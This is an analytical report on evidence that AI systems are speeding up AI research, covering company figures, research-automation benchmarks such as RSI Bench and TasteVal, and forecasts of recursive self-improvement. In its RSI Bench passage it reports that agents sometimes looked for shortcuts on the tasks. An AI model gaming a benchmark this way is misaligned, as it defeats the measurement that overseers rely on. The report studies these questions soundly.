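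Later figures are a reason for caution. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports from Anthropic's securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If this figure and the earlier one count code in the same way, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. METR's public estimates don't suggest that progress sped up by nearly as much.

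### Who leads the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so any bias those models share would affect it. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027.

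A 26% share is compatible with very different speed-ups. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the work that people lead would also have to go many times faster, with Claude writing the code and running the tests. One Anthropic employee described roughly this arrangement, in which people have the ideas and the models carry them out about ten times as fast as before.

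OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows a similar division of labor. It compares the running time of the company's agents with its researchers' working hours. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

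The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. Very little of their output was high-level planning. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel with the same main title, describes how uneven the agents' abilities are. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's benchmark is about a working week.

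OpenAI's September post also contains an accidental test of whether compute is scarce. In August, the company moved work on Astra to more secure systems, and over the following week the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Training of other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost immediately. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if they were short of chips rather than ideas.

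### Research without a person in charge

AI can speed up research while people still choose what to try. If models could also make that choice, people's time would no longer limit the pace of research. Several tests from autumn 2026 measure how close models are to being able to do this.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing models and making them run faster. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them. Each attempt works like this:

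1. The agent gets code, data, models and a method that already works, with up to 12 hours on an H100, a chip commonly used to train AI.
2. It runs experiments and can check its progress on a validation test as often as it likes.
3. It submits its improved method.
4. The software scores the method on a hidden test, by how much of the gap between the starting method and a theoretically perfect score it closes.

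For example, if the starting method solves 11% of problems and the agent's method solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 points and scores 71%. Of the 13 models Yi and Gosai tested, GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

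The scores are low partly because 100% may be impossible. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as one example of a perfect score, but no model can reach that on ordinary text, because the next word can't always be predicted with certainty. Researchers might value a discovery that cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.8, but it would close less than 7% of the gap to zero. Without scores for human experts on the same tasks, 29.7% does not show whether the models are better or worse than people. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

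Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares models' research with a human result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether models could find a new training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. That method was Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation, in which a model learns from feedback on its own mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the models' best efforts achieved 15% of self-distillation's improvement. On competitive programming, 15% of self-distillation's lead over GRPO would be about one point.

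This is a demanding comparison because it uses a single successful paper. Most of the many human researchers looking for better training methods in the same period did not find one as good. But a developer that wanted models to replace its researchers would need them to make occasional discoveries of this size, and these models did not come close.

In *FrontierML*, a set of 25 research tasks from the company Synthetic Sciences, agents get 12 hours and must design their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested fell short of the target.

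### Can models judge what is worth trying?

Better judgement would make limited computing power less of a constraint on AI research, because researchers who choose good experiments need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that differences in programming skill did not affect the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

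For the tasks in the test, an efficiency of 2.3 is as good as having 2.3 times as many chips. If that efficiency carried over to Anthropic's most important experiments, fixed compute would slow the development of new models much less. However, each of those experiments may take weeks on thousands of chips, and eight smaller tasks can't show whether a model would choose such large experiments equally well.

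Anthropic tested a narrower kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It deliberately picked 129 moments from real sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's answer was better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If weak and strong choices were equally common, Mythos Preview would do better about 42% of the time, which would make it a useful second opinion but not yet a better guide than the researcher.

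Models do worse when they have to judge a proposal without seeing any results. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would typically score within about five points of 50%, so 60% is not far from chance. Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that they did no better, with Astra below 50%.

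The difference between the two tests may come from feedback. In TasteVal, a model can try something, see that it failed and change course, and its score depends on the results of the experiments. In TASTE, it has to predict the opinions of experts, who do not always agree. A model trained on checked attempts has had a lot of practice at tasks like those in TasteVal, but little at judging ideas whose value nobody will know for months.

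### Is AI research checkable enough?

Much of the dispute over recursive self-improvement is about how much of AI research a model can check as it works. Attempts to make training code run faster are extremely easy to check, because a model can time each version and confirm that it still gives the right results. On Anthropic's standard test of this kind, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

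Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making a model bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that major new ideas are years apart. On this view, AI would bring compounding gains even if it never learned to choose research directions, because each person could direct far more work. Anthropic's best example is a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two people closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best possible result. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

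Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's study. Current models can prove difficult theorems but cannot run a medium-sized internet business. If they still speed up AI research greatly, that research must be more like a well-defined subject such as mathematics than like business. The weakness in this argument is that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Research aimed at raising benchmark scores has a built-in check, so it could speed up greatly while progress at other kinds of work did not.

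Patel and Greenblatt's August argument over expert-made data concerns the same problem. If Patel is right about how much models depend on experts, AI developers would need more expert work for each gain, and faster programming would not provide that work. Greenblatt thinks models can do much of it themselves. His idea of hiding bugs in training code would turn part of AI research into a task with a known answer. This would give a model practice at finding faults in an experiment, but not at deciding which experiment to run.

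Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building their successors but friction in the process uses up part of each gain. In the simple model, friction lowers *g*, perhaps to below *h*, and improvement continues without running away.

Ramez Naam bases his scepticism on a comparison of METR's trend with work inside AI companies. He found that the length of task models could handle at OpenAI grew slowly, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up unless people can get most of the benefit from models that handle only short tasks. That may be possible, since a researcher can hand over dozens of short tasks a day, but the researcher's attention then limits the speed-up.

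Other forecasters, at the AI Futures Project, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so their forecast does not independently support METR's conclusion.

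Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details, so outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed the limits on computing power. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

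One doubling is not enough to tell how *g* compares with *h*. If a step that used to take 12 months now takes six, the next two might also take six months each, because the new tools gave Anthropic a single lasting boost, or they might take three months and then one and a half. Under Cotra's assumptions, even holding the pace at six months would require AI to help researchers more every month, because the number of human researchers can't grow fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. METR's data cover only one year at the faster pace and are consistent with both patterns.
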